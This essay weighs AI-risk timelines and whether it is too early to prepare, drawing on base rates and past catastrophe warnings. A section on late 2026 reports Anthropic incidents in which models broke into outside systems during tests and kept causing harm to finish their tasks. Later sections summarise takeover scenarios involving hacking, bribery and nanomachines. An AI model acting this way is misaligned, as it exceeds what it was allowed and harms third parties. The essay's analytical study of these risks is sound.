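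This answers the charge that the model must treat AGI and the Messiah alike. It won't persuade someone who already thinks AGI is crazy, since they will choose the inputs for crazy events, but the two sides can see which input they disagree about. The reply about Mars also applies to AGI. If a colony would show signs in advance, AGI might too, and then looking for those signs should work better than counting years.

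### Objections to the model

Later discoveries build on earlier ones, so AGI was surely less likely in 1957 than in 1970, but the basic model makes the first year the most likely. Davidson tested versions in which researchers had to complete several separate tasks, keeping the chance of AGI within the first hundred years at about 25 percent. The chance of AGI by 2036 rose from 4.2 percent to 5.4 percent with two tasks and 6.9 percent with a hundred, because early success became less likely and the fixed total shifted probability to later years. When the tasks had to be completed in a fixed order, the yearly chances after fifty years were still within about a factor of two of the basic model's.

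These versions leave open how many problems remain. Davidson calculated the chance of AGI by 2036 if researchers had been working on one, two or three independent problems since 1956 without solving them. Even with Laplace's overly generous starting point, the chance was 20 percent with one problem, 4 percent with two and 0.8 percent with three. This is probably a sceptic's best use of the model, but the sceptic would have to name the problems and show that progress on one wouldn't help with the others. That could be difficult, since deep learning improved image recognition, translation and Go playing within a few years of each other.

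The inputs are also subjective, as Davidson admitted. He called all four arguments from reference classes fairly weak and published a tool that lets readers enter their own numbers. But he argued that reasonable choices still put the probability of AGI by 2036 between roughly 1 and 18 percent. That range is wide, but in 2021 it counted against being sure either that AGI would arrive by then or that it wouldn't.

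A more awkward problem is that small changes to the goal might not change the inputs. Someone who used a slightly more demanding definition of AGI would probably look at the same four classes and choose 1/300 again. Superintelligence is a bigger change, and Davidson thought his most informative class would be less relevant to it. On the same limited evidence, superintelligence by 2036 must be less likely than AGI by 2036, but the model doesn't give a good way to work out how much less.

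The most serious objection is that the model ignores what AI can do. Davidson left this out deliberately because he wanted a starting point that people could adjust. He agreed that a model like his is less useful when people can measure how far they have to go. For example, engineers could predict the number of transistors on a chip by extending a steady trend. In 2021 he thought AI systems were still so far from AGI that their abilities were a reason to lower the probability of reaching it in the next few years.

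### When a base rate breaks

Of Davidson's four classes, the mathematical conjectures had the best data, but their base rate has since proved far too low. At 1/170 a year, mathematicians should solve about one problem from a list of 100 every 20 months. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found in December that 32 of the top 100 had been solved in the previous six months, compared with an earlier record of four in a whole year.

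The old rate had been a decent guide until then. It implies that about 20 of the 100 problems should have been solved between 1992 and 2025, and the actual number was below 32. For the six months that djbinder studied, it implies 0.3 problems, about a hundredth of the number actually solved.

A list of the most famous problems could exaggerate the change if AI companies concentrated on them. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems before its big release in October. It released results on 372, of which 63 percent were full solutions. That makes about 234 full solutions, or 6 percent of the problems it tried. At 1/170 a year, solving that many would have taken about ten years. The results surprised even mathematicians. Tim Santens told Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) that he had thought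 one of the results was "complete science fiction".

The base rate failed because it measured how often people solved problems when people did all the work. Then AI began doing much of the work, at a cost that Leech and colleagues put very roughly at $100 to $1,000 per result. The history of conjectures gave no warning of this, though anyone following AI's scores on hard mathematics tests would have had at least some warning.

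Davidson's estimate for AGI could fail in the same way, since his 11 research aims also came from fields where people came up with the ideas. AI now does some of the work of AI research. This may not have sped up the whole field yet, but if it does, a year of research will no longer be the same kind of trial.

### Adding what we know about AI

People now know a great deal that Davidson's isolated observer didn't, and they can use Bayes' rule to update the prior. A probability of 2.3 percent equals odds of about 1 to 42. If AI's achievements in 2026 are five times as likely if AGI will arrive by 2036 than if it won't, the odds become 5 to 42, a probability of about 11 percent. If the achievements are twenty times as likely, the probability is about 32 percent.

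Both multipliers are invented. Choosing a realistic one requires the inside view, which means asking how many of the remaining gaps in AI's abilities are serious and how fast they are closing. But a multiplier of 20 changes the answer much more than any reasonable adjustment to v or the starting year, so the direct evidence now deserves more attention than the prior.

There is also reason to think the multiplier is well above one. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years ago, sceptical computer scientists, himself included, would have said they expected clear warning signs before AI could take over the world, such as AI agents escaping containment and AI solving major mathematical problems. They would have said they would start to worry when they saw those signs. He thinks the signs have now appeared and is impatient with people who respond by choosing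 new ones.

The signs that the sceptics named in advance are better evidence than an impressive result picked out afterwards. They don't settle when AGI will arrive, because the sceptics were saying what would make them take the danger seriously, not what would happen ten years before AGI.

No similar evidence has raised the odds of a warp drive. The research on negative energy counts against one, but the 90 percent chance that a warp drive is impossible already reflects that research, so lowering the 0.03 percent further would count the same evidence twice.

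## Whether it is too early to prepare

Andrew Ng's comparison with overpopulation on Mars and Yann LeCun's with jet aircraft rest on roughly three premises:

1. The danger is far off.
2. Work that people do before they know the machine's design is mostly wasted.
3. Effort is scarce, so wasted work has a real cost.

The first premise isn't enough by itself. Retirement is decades away for a 25-year-old, who should probably start saving anyway. Ng seems to have seen this, because he also said that evil AI was so far away "that I don't know how to productively work on that", as quoted in *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns*, a LessWrong discussion. (UFAI stands for unfriendly AI.)

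### An asteroid due in fifty years

Stuart Russell answered Ng in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019). He argued that the right time to worry about a problem depends on how long a solution will take as well as when the problem will occur. If astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit Earth in 2069, governments would start work at once rather than wait until 2068, because they couldn't know in advance how much time they needed.

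SMPAG, the space agencies' joint planning group, advises agencies to start planning missions when an object more than 50 metres across has a greater than 1 percent chance of hitting the Earth within 50 years (*Recommended Criteria & Thresholds for Action for Potential NEO Impact Threat*, 2018). Several decades would leave time to send a probe to study the object before trying to deflect it. Emergency planning on the ground can start later, when the impact is within 20 years and more than 10 percent likely.

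In January 2025, astronomers gave the asteroid 2024 YR4 a 1.3 percent chance of hitting the Earth in December 2032. Kofler recounts in *Near Earth Asteroids* that the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group decided to keep watching but thought it too early to plan a specific mission. The probability rose to 3.1 percent, then fell to 0.004 percent by February 24. Waiting was sensible even with a possible impact less than eight years away, because telescopes would soon provide much better information. Someone who wants to put off work on AI risk should likewise be able to say what they are waiting for, as LeCun did when he asked for a design that could learn as well as a cat.

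The asteroid example favors Russell's side a little. Astronomers would know the date of the impact, and engineers have some idea what to do about it, since NASA changed a small asteroid's orbit in 2022 by crashing a spacecraft into it. Nobody knows when superintelligence will arrive, and nobody has a tested way to control it. The uncertain date is a reason to start sooner, but Ng was complaining about the lack of a method.

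Russell also replied that the Mars comparison is false. It sounds convincing partly because nobody expects anyone to move billions of people to Mars, but companies and governments were already spending vast sums on making AI more capable. He thought a better comparison was a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe, drink or eat there.

This version changes both the amount of money and the kind of problem. Settlers would need air immediately, but overcrowding would become a problem only after the settlement had succeeded for generations. If the first superintelligence could be fatal, controlling it is like supplying air. If trouble would build up slowly enough to correct mistakes, Ng's comparison to overcrowding is closer.

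Russell had already argued about timing in 2016 with Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI. Etzioni asked AI researchers when they expected superintelligence. Of the 80 who replied, 7.5 percent said in 10 to 25 years, 67.5 percent said in more than 25 years, and 25 percent said never, according to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*. Etzioni described 25 years as "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and concluded that few experts considered AI a threat.

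Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* that the survey hadn't asked about threats. Russell had answered "more than 25 years" in the survey and was worried anyway. They added that by Etzioni's logic people should also ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change. Etzioni responded that claims about risk should rest on data, which he said his article had provided, and that time would settle the remaining differences, but he didn't defend the 25-year cut-off.

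Dafoe and Russell were right about the survey. But climate change is an example that favors their argument, because by 2016 scientists could measure the warming and knew that cutting emissions would limit it.

### Working on a machine nobody has designed

The economist Robin Hanson has made perhaps the best case for waiting. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, recorded in 2019, he agreed that AI would deserve a lot of effort at some point, but argued that people will know more later and will have more to spend if they save their resources now. He thought useful work on future problems usually begins with concrete designs, so someone who tried in the year 1000 to found a field to study nuclear war or police invasions of privacy would have achieved nothing. He also worried that early warnings would teach the public to ignore later ones.

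Hanson allowed one exception. If AI might arrive suddenly and nobody could influence it afterwards, people would have to prepare early because they wouldn't know when their last chance was. He thought this unlikely because most innovation consists of many small improvements. He also expected human-level AI to take at least a century.

The example of the year 1000 is persuasive because scholars then had no nuclear physics on which to base nuclear policy, not simply because they were early. But people can sometimes understand a problem well before they know what the machine will look like. Russell thinks this is true of AI. He argues that a machine pursuing almost any goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. If he is right, the problem affects many possible designs, and researchers can study it without knowing which one will succeed.

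Mars itself provides an example of useful early work. NASA adopted rules in 1963 to avoid carrying Earth's microbes to the Moon, Mars and Venus, according to the National Academies' *The Goals, Rationales, and Definition of Planetary Protection* (2017). The next year COSPAR, an international committee on space research, required the chance of a lander carrying a single living organism to be below 1 in 10,000, according to the National Academies' *Preventing the Forward Contamination of Mars* (2006). No spacecraft reached the Martian surface until 1971.

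Nobody in 1964 knew exactly what a Mars lander would look like, but biologists knew that it could carry microbes and that heat would kill them. NASA later treated its Viking landers with dry heat in a purpose-built oven. The rules for preventing contamination needed repeated revision, and SpaceNews reported in 2018 that an expert committee found the policies from the Apollo and Viking era outdated. Those policies were still good enough for Viking, but it is harder to say whether they protected Mars, because nobody knows if stray microbes could have spread there.

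The other famous precedent is the meeting at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. Grace notes in a case study that the technology was only a few years old. Some researchers feared that bacteria with new genes might cause new diseases, and leading scientists had called for a pause, as Central Florida Public Media's *50 years after a seminal conference big questions about biotechnology remain* (2025) recounts. The meeting produced guidelines that let most of the research resume, with stricter containment for riskier experiments.

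The feared epidemics never came, and regulators relaxed the rules over the following years. Perhaps the precautions worked, but most biologists came to think that the danger had been smaller than they first believed. They could hardly have known this in 1975. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) quotes the biologist Philippe Kourilsky, who asked how anyone could find out the truth without experimenting and taking at least a little risk. The precautions caused some delay and required some expensive laboratories, which seems reasonable for a danger that nobody could yet measure.

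Asilomar is weaker evidence for early work than the Mars rules, because the scientists already had the technology in their laboratories. It supports studying today's AI more than planning for an unknown design. People also tend to remember early work that proved useful, so two good examples don't show that early work usually is.

### Which work should come first

Effort is scarce, but that affects different kinds of work differently. Toby Ord, a philosopher writing for the Global Priorities Project in 2014, compared predicting the future to being nearsighted. Someone who spends ten years on a distant danger may find that she chose the wrong danger or the wrong solution, or that others would have solved it anyway. Ord thought specific research on a distant risk could easily be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later.

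Ord thought other work, such as checking whether a field is going in the wrong direction or training people, was worth more if people did it early. An hour spent recruiting might produce a hundred hours of work later, though that figure sounds optimistic. Some research also has to happen in order, just as builders can't start the tenth floor of a skyscraper before the ninth. So he advised doing more of the general work first and leaving most of the specific research for later.

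Hanson was less keen on building a field early. He said the time it takes to build one should roughly match the time until people need it. That is close to Russell's principle, and the two disagree mainly about how much time is left.

### The time left and the time needed

Both views suggest a rule: preparation should start when the time left may be shorter than the time needed. The word "may" matters because both quantities are uncertain. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the chances are as follows:

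| Time left before the danger | Chance | Time needed to prepare | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 20% | 5 years | 40% |
| 30 years | 30% | 20 years | 40% |
| 80 years | 50% | 40 years | 20% |

The average time left is 51 years and the average time needed is 18, so it might seem safe to wait 33 years. But suppose people start today. If only 10 years are left, they will be late unless the work takes 5 years, which gives a 60 percent chance of being late. If 30 years are left, they will be late only if the work takes 40 years, a 20 percent chance. If 80 years are left, they will finish in time. The total chance of being late is

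0.2 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0 = 18%

If the two quantities are independent, waiting 15 years raises the chance to 38 percent, and waiting 33 years raises it to 50 percent. The averages are misleading because most of the danger comes from cases where time is short.

This calculation assumes that early work is as good as later work, which Ng, LeCun and Hanson would all dispute. Suppose instead that the machine's design becomes clear only ten years before the danger, and that a year of work before then is worth a fraction of a year afterwards:

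| Value of a year of early work | Chance of being late if people start today | Chance of being late if they wait for the design |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of a later year | 40% | 60% |
| A tenth of a later year | 60% | 60% |

At a tenth, which is about Ord's figure for specific research, starting early makes no difference in this example. Even with 80 years left, people would get only 17 years' worth of work done, which is enough for the case that needs 5 years but not for the next-hardest case, which needs 20.

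The critics' second premise can defeat the argument for starting now, but it leaves a 60 percent chance of not being ready. If useful work can't begin until the design appears, people have a stronger reason to slow down at that point and give themselves more than ten years to prepare.

### Should someone work on warp-drive safety?

The strongest objection to the rule is that it seems to require preparation for almost anything. For example, a warp drive may arrive before people are ready for one, so the rule may imply that governments should pay for warp-drive safety too.

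A few physicists already do something like this for warp drives. McMonigal, Lewis and O'Byrne (2012), in *The Alcubierre Warp Drive*, calculated what happens to particles in the path of a warp bubble. A faster-than-light bubble would trap some of them at its front and give them enormous energy. When the ship stopped, these particles could kill people at the destination. *Exploring Particle Geodesics in a Warp Drive Spacetime* (2026) finds that a slower-than-light bubble would give the ship modest protection from dust and meteors, and that simple changes to the design could make it safer. This work needs only a few people and some computer time.

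Expected value, which multiplies each outcome's value by its probability, gives a rough idea of how much more the subject deserves. The first row below comes from the earlier calculation with Davidson's formula, which ignores everything AI has achieved, and the next two rows are invented.

| | AGI | Warp drive |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of arriving in 2027–2036 | 2.3% | 0.03% |
| Chance that it would then kill everyone | 10% | 1% |
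| Share of that danger a research programme would remove | 1% | 0.1% |
| Chance that the programme prevents the disaster | 1 in 43,000 | 1 in 330 million |
| Expected lives saved, out of 8 billion | 184,000 | 24 |

If the best charities can save a life for about $5,000, the AGI programme would be worth up to about $900 million and the warp-drive programme up to $120,000. On these numbers, warp-drive safety deserves some work, but not much. Waiting would also do little harm, because anyone who wanted to build a faster-than-light drive would first have to find a way to gather negative energy, which would probably give everyone plenty of notice.

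The third row is the weakest part of this reply. It measures tractability, meaning how much difference the work would make, and we have no record to base an estimate on. If AI research removed only 0.0001 percent of the danger, the programme would save about 18 expected lives, fewer than the warp-drive programme would. A critic can therefore accept that AI is dangerous and still think that working on it now is a poor use of money.

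Another version of the objection is that AI risk is a case of Pascal's mugging. In this thought experiment, a stranger asks for your wallet and promises in return to save an astronomical number of people by magic. However little you believe him, he can name a number so large that handing over the wallet has the higher expected value, yet almost everyone thinks you should keep it.

Whether AI safety is a Pascal's mugging depends on the chance of making a difference, not on the size of the risk. People often reply that it can't be a mugging because the risk is high, but *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high* shows why this is a mistake. Imagine that God will flip a coin to send everyone to heaven or hell, and a stranger offers to make it land on heaven in exchange for your wallet. The risk of hell is 50 percent, but that doesn't make the stranger's offer any more believable.

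The post then argues that this chance is high enough for most readers, because they are at most about four acquaintances away from presidents and the heads of AI companies. That isn't very convincing, since most people are also a few acquaintances away from a central banker and have no influence on interest rates. A commenter argued more convincingly that many tiny contributions can add up to a large one.

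Pilots plan for an engine failure before every take-off, although according to *Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian*, a jet engine fails only about once in 400,000 flight hours. Each of these briefings has far less than a one-in-a-million chance of preventing a crash, but most people consider them sensible. By that standard, a 1 in 43,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe is quite large.

But engineers know the failure rate of jet engines from millions of flights. A commenter on the aviation post suggested being suspicious of small probabilities that lack solid evidence, because they could be wrong by many orders of magnitude. The same objection applies to the AGI figures in the table.

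*How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (Hiller and Hasan, 2023) offers a different way out, a "many muggers" reply. One possible stranger might reward you for paying, but another might reward you for refusing, so the first possibility is no reason to pay. This reply works against AI safety research only if the research is about as likely to cause a disaster as to prevent one. The research could do some harm, for example by making companies overconfident, but that doesn't make the two outcomes equally likely.

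### The timing premise in late 2026

When Ng and LeCun made their comparisons, researchers mostly had to imagine how a capable AI agent might misbehave, but they now have real cases. In September, Anthropic (2026) reported on four incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems during security tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected.

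In July, Anthropic suggested that the models attacked real systems because they believed they were in a simulation. After a closer look, it found that they had tended to dismiss or misread evidence that the systems were real, and had been willing to do harm to complete their tasks. In the most serious case, researchers reran parts of the test with clearer signs that the target was real. The model acknowledged the possible harm more often but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unmistakable.

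The incidents were a long way from a takeover. The models pursued only their assigned tasks, didn't hide what they had done and didn't work together. They also ran without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its released products. None of this shows when superintelligence will arrive, so the first premise, that the danger is far off, is still neither proven nor refuted.

The second premise has weakened much more. Researchers no longer have to wait for a design to study how an AI agent justifies a harmful act, because they can experiment on systems that do it. In one simulated test, the worst model was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for two newer ones. LeCun may be right that developers will abandon language models, in which case some of this work will be wasted. But Hanson advised waiting until problems appear in a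 substantial form, and some now have.

LeCun also has some support here, because the newer models behave better, as his comparison with aircraft would suggest. But he was also counting on sandboxes, and in these incidents the sandbox had a hole in it. Anthropic's usual checks before release had not shown that the models might behave this badly.

Anthropic couldn't find a single root cause for the biased reasoning. If a company with full access to its own models can't reliably predict this behaviour before release, preparing for much more capable models probably won't be quick. Anthropic wants safety research to mature faster than AI's abilities, and supports a coordinated way of controlling the pace of development.

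## Comparisons with earlier warnings of catastrophe

A technology can arrive without causing the disaster that people feared. Physicists began to worry in 1942 that an atomic bomb might set fire to the air, but the first one exploded in July 1945 without doing so. The claim that superintelligence would be dangerous should therefore be compared with earlier warnings of catastrophe, not with earlier predictions of new machines. The biologists at Asilomar feared new diseases, but other scientists and engineers have feared the end of all life on Earth.

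### Setting fire to the air

At a meeting in Berkeley in 1942, the physicist Edward Teller warned that an atomic bomb might heat the air enough to make nitrogen nuclei fuse. Fusion would heat more air, so the reaction might spread around the world. Hans Bethe, who headed the theory division at Los Alamos, thought this very unlikely, but nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) describes how Robert Oppenheimer took a train to discuss the problem with Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Chicago laboratory. According to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, Compton later said it would have been better to accept Nazi rule than to risk ending mankind.

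Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the case against the danger in a secret report in 1946:

1. When hot nitrogen nuclei fuse, they heat the air around them.
2. The nuclei pass much of this heat to electrons, which give it off as X-rays.
3. Air is transparent to X-rays, so the energy escapes.
4. The reaction can spread only if fusion supplies energy faster than the X-rays carry it away.

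When Manhattan Project physicists calculated whether a nuclear bomb could ignite the atmosphere, they assumed the worst where they lacked data, for example that nitrogen nuclei fuse whenever they touch. Even so, they found that the air would lose more energy than fusion released at every temperature. The margin shrank as the air got hotter, but reaching the most worrying temperature would have taken more than a thousand tonnes of fissile material, even if every atom of it had split, and the first bomb contained only about six kilograms of plutonium.

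The report ended less confidently than it began. Its last page, which Nuclear Secrecy Blog quotes, allows for a "distant possibility" that the air might burn in some more complicated way and recommends further work. Scientists at Oak Ridge measured nitrogen fusion in the 1950s and found it even less likely than the report had assumed. In 1979 two other physicists calculated that igniting the oceans would require twenty times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, as they contain, and a bomb about 400,000 times as powerful as the largest ever exploded.

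Compton reportedly told an interviewer that he would have stopped the project if the chance of catastrophe had exceeded three in a million, and that the estimate had come out slightly lower. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, couldn't see how any calculation had produced that number. He asked Bethe, who suggested that Compton had made it up and that it was far too high. *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (2021) recounts that Enrico Fermi jokingly took bets at the test on whether the bomb would destroy the world.

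This case gives little support to the view that it is too early to study AI risk. The physicists investigated the danger before they had a working bomb, which was possible because the danger depended more on the properties of air than on the bomb's design. The case also shows that one false alarm proves little about a technology's safety. Nuclear weapons did not ignite the atmosphere, but they were still among the most dangerous things people had ever made. In October 1945 Teller wrote that the danger of a hydrogen bomb "does not lie in physical nature but in human behavior".

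### Grey goo

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Eric Drexler described tiny machines called molecular assemblers and warned that an assembler able to copy itself from ordinary materials might never stop. He imagined one that took a thousand seconds to make a copy. After ten hours and 36 doublings there would be about 69 billion of them, and in less than two days they would outweigh the Earth, if they didn't run out of raw material first. This became known as the "grey goo" problem.

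Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, brought the warning about self-copying nanomachines to a much larger audience in Wired magazine in 2000. He grouped them with engineered diseases and intelligent robots, and argued that people should give up research into the most dangerous technologies.

Others tried to work out whether grey goo was possible. The nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas calculated in 2000 that machines that consumed living things quickly would give off enough heat to be detected. Richard Smalley, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist, argued that assemblers couldn't work because the "fingers" they used to place atoms would be too fat and too sticky. Drexler rejected Smalley's argument but changed his mind about how likely an accident was. In 2004 he and Chris Phoenix argued that a molecular factory wouldn't need machines that could copy themselves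 and survive in the wild. They said such machines would be hard to design and useless to a manufacturer, so nobody was likely to make one by mistake, though someone might still make one on purpose. Drexler said he wished he had never used the term "grey goo".

Nobody has built an assembler, so the absence of grey goo isn't evidence either way about whether assemblers would be safe. The accident seemed unlikely because manufacturers had no reason to build the dangerous kind of machine. That reassurance doesn't apply to AI. As Nielsen points out, developers make money by giving AI systems more freedom to act, because personal assistants, trading systems and military robots all work better that way.

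### Black holes and strangelets

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island was about to start a new particle collider, the RHIC, that would smash gold nuclei together. Someone wrote to Scientific American to ask whether it might create a black hole. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that it wouldn't, but he mentioned the possibility of a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter containing particles called strange quarks. A strangelet with a negative charge might attract ordinary nuclei, absorb them and grow until it had consumed the Earth. Wilczek called this "not plausible", but *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) reports that his comments led to a surge of questions from the media.

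Brookhaven had four physicists, including Jaffe, Busza and Wilczek, assess the danger from its particle collider, RHIC. *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* argued that a strangelet disaster required four separate things to be true, and that theory counted against them. It also argued that the Moon has survived billions of years of similar collisions caused by cosmic rays.

Kent thought the physicists had handled the probabilities badly. An early version of their report said that an upper limit of roughly 1 in 10,000 on the chance of destroying the Earth left "a comfortable margin of error". The real chance could have been zero, but a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing about six billion people would mean 600,000 expected deaths. After Kent's criticism, the physicists removed the reassuring remarks and said the theoretical arguments were convincing enough without them. Kent complained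 that the government had approved the collider partly on the basis of the original version.

The same worries returned with the Large Hadron Collider at CERN. A physicist there spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explained why nobody should take such a number at face value. The argument behind it might contain a mistake, so

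P(disaster) = P(argument sound) × P(disaster if sound) + P(argument flawed) × P(disaster if flawed)

They assumed, for the sake of argument, that only one in 10,000 arguments of this quality contains a serious error. If the chance of disaster given such an error is 1 in 1,000, a number invented here, then the second term is 1 in 10 million, vastly more than 10⁻⁴⁰. Mistakes do happen. For example, later work in string theory undermined an assumption behind Wilczek's dismissal of black holes. Both colliders have since run for years without harming anyone.

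### Whether anyone can do the same sum for AI

Nobody has a calculation for AI like the one physicists made about igniting the nitrogen in the atmosphere. They knew which laws applied and could assume the worst about the few quantities they hadn't measured. Assuming the worst about a superintelligence's goals and abilities simply yields a disaster. There is also no natural evidence comparable to the cosmic-ray collisions used to judge the safety of particle colliders. Nielsen says that the study of superintelligence is "still at the toy model stage", and compares it to climate science in the early twentieth century, when leading scientists reached opposite conclusions from different simple models. He adds that a superintelligence might do something decisive that people can't foresee, a difficulty climate scientists never had.

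Manhattan Project physicists feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, then calculated that it would not. No comparable calculation exists for AI. The lack of one isn't evidence that AI is dangerous, but it also means that a critic can't use the atmosphere case to conclude that fears about AI are unfounded.

Still, none of these three disasters happened, and a sceptic can fairly ask why the next warning should be different. One answer is that people remember these cases because the fears now seem absurd. Other warnings, such as those about asbestos, leaded petrol and the ozone layer, were right. But those dangers were much smaller than extinction, so they are better evidence for taking warnings seriously in general than for the warning about AI.

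Oren Etzioni, whose survey Russell disputed in 2016, compared fears of AI to those of weavers who threw their shoes into mechanical looms. He said that people are frightened when they don't know how an invention will affect them. Russell replied that this was like calling nuclear engineers Luddites for saying that a fission reaction needs to be controlled. He also listed several early computer scientists who had worried about AI, including Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener, whose fears could hardly have come from ignorance.

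Russell's answer seems right, and the weavers are a bad example. The story of them throwing their shoes into looms is probably a legend, but many of the workers who broke machines in the early nineteenth century knew the machines well and expected them to lower wages. Handloom weavers' earnings did collapse. Russell also mentions hearing people argue that no machine will ever kill millions of humans because none ever has, but the same reasoning would have ruled out every kind of disaster before it first happened.

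### Putting numbers on the danger

Freitas-Groff, whose 2023 collection of reference classes came up earlier, is one of the few people to have estimated the danger from past cases. His estimates assume that someone builds AI more capable than people. These are his figures for the chance that it causes human extinction within fifty years:

| Class | Lowest | Weighted average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
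| Arrival of a more capable species | 0 | 6.7% | 67% |
| Threatening inventions | 0.6% | 3.9% | 6.3% |
| Serious product defects | Almost 0 | 2.3% | 58.5% |
| AI accidents so far | 0 | 0.07% | 0.1% |
| Other suggested causes of extinction, such as asteroids | 0 | 0.005% | 0.06% |

He combined the classes in different ways and got chances of extinction from AI by 2070 ranging from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. In a comment on the report, Freitas-Groff says his own estimates are higher.

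The high end of the range depends mostly on what humans did to other animals. About two thirds of the genera (groups of related species) of very large animals died out after people reached their part of the world. But humans are only one of four living genera of great apes, and the others don't seem to have wiped out any animals. Averaging over all four genera lowers the figure to 17 percent, and averaging over all 72 primate genera lowers it to about 1 percent. Someone who thinks human intelligence explains the extinctions will prefer the two-thirds figure, since a superintelligence would presumably be more like humans than like other primates in that respect.

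Large animals did much worse in the Americas and Australia, where humans arrived suddenly, than in Africa and Eurasia. Freitas-Groff takes this as a rough warning about AI that improves very quickly.

The lowest figures come from asteroids, exploding stars and similar threats. Freitas-Groff thinks these figures are probably too low for AI, because most of these threats have no goals and so don't seek out survivors. The product figures are the least convincing because they depend heavily on what counts as a defect. The 58.5 percent figure is the share of car models that manufacturers recall for any reason within fifty years, and few recalls involve anything comparable to a global catastrophe.

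He also estimated that between 5 and 60 percent of the resources people now control would pass to AI. Forecasts of how much work machines will automate raise this estimate, and the record of other intelligent animals, which control very little, lowers it. He was surprised that AI control came out so much more likely than extinction. But control of resources isn't always a catastrophe. Governments and companies own much of the world's wealth, and most people would rather have them than not. A company that automates its accounts also still controls its money.

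### What fifty safe inventions would show

The class of threatening inventions shows how he turned a record with no extinctions into a probability. He started, in effect, with half an imaginary extinction and half an imaginary escape, so that

chance of extinction from the next invention = (extinctions + 0.5) / (inventions + 1)

If people have made 50 inventions that might have seemed capable of ending humanity, and none did, then adding half an imaginary case of each outcome to the record gives a chance of 0.5/51, or about 1 percent, that the next one ends humanity. Laplace's rule adds a whole case of each outcome and gives 1/52, or nearly 2 percent.

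The number of inventions counted makes a bigger difference. Freitas-Groff's figures imply that he counted from 7 to about 80, depending on what he considered threatening and whether he grouped similar inventions. This is why the results in the table range from 6.3 to 0.6 percent.

A record of 50 inventions without a catastrophe is also consistent with some risk from each one. If each had carried a 1 percent risk, the chance of surviving all of them would still have been about 60 percent. Even at nearly 9 percent each, the chance would have been 1 percent.

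There is a further problem, which is that nobody can ever observe a human extinction in the past. Imagine 1,000 planets whose inhabitants each make 50 dangerous inventions:

| Risk from each invention | Planets with survivors | Extinctions in the survivors' own history |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 951 | 0 |
| 1% | 605 | 0 |
| 5% | 77 | 0 |

Historians on any surviving planet will find no past catastrophe that killed everyone, whether the planet was safe or very lucky. A visitor who picked a planet at random and found people alive would have some evidence that the risk was low. Philosophers disagree about how much the survivors can learn from being alive. Freitas-Groff thinks this problem matters less for recent, man-made dangers than for natural ones.

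No one would be left to observe a catastrophe that killed everyone. One way around this problem is to look for destruction that observers would survive. If collisions between cosmic rays created deadly strangelets, the strangelets should sometimes destroy distant stars, and we would still be here to notice. Another way is to count smaller disasters, which leave witnesses. Freitas-Groff did this with recorded AI accidents, but few had killed anyone, and none of the statistical curves he tried fitted the data.

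### Nanomachines inside the takeover stories

The warp-drive comparison is stronger when critics apply it to particular stories of how AI might take over. *Set Sail For Fail?* quotes one that Eliezer Yudkowsky told in 2022. An AI emails DNA sequences to companies that make proteins to order, then persuades or bribes someone to mix the results. The mixture forms a tiny factory, which builds artificial bacteria out of diamond-like material. These multiply using sunlight and air, spread around the world on high winds, hide in people's blood and all strike at once. In another story, a superintelligence discovers a pattern of buzzes and hums that puts anyone who hears it into a trance.

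The first story relies on Drexler's molecular manufacturing, which nobody has achieved in the forty years since he described it, so a reader can doubt it without being closed-minded. It is still more plausible than a warp drive, because living cells already build molecular machines and copy themselves, and no known physical law means it would need anything like negative energy. Fusion power is probably a closer comparison. There is no similar evidence that the hypnotic sound is possible.

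The danger could still be real even if the nanomachine story is wrong. Yudkowsky offered the nanomachines as one example of what a superintelligence could do, and it might do something else. But people who make this argument should be able to describe what else it might do.

*Set Sail For Fail?* assumes, for the sake of argument, that the technological pessimists are right. Its AI has no advanced nanotechnology, makes no revolutionary discoveries, can't greatly improve itself and is no more persuasive than the best human con artist. It still thinks fast, remembers everything it has read and plans better than people do. The essay argues that such an AI would still be dangerous, because it could gain more resources through hacking, bribery and impersonation. The essay also grants that the same AI could have done very little in seventeenth-century London, so the danger depends partly on how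 connected the world is.

This removes most of the science fiction, but the essay still makes some large assumptions: that AGI exists, that safety research has failed, and that someone has given the machine the goal of making the Earth uninhabitable. So it can show at most what a hostile AI might be able to do, not how likely anyone is to build one.

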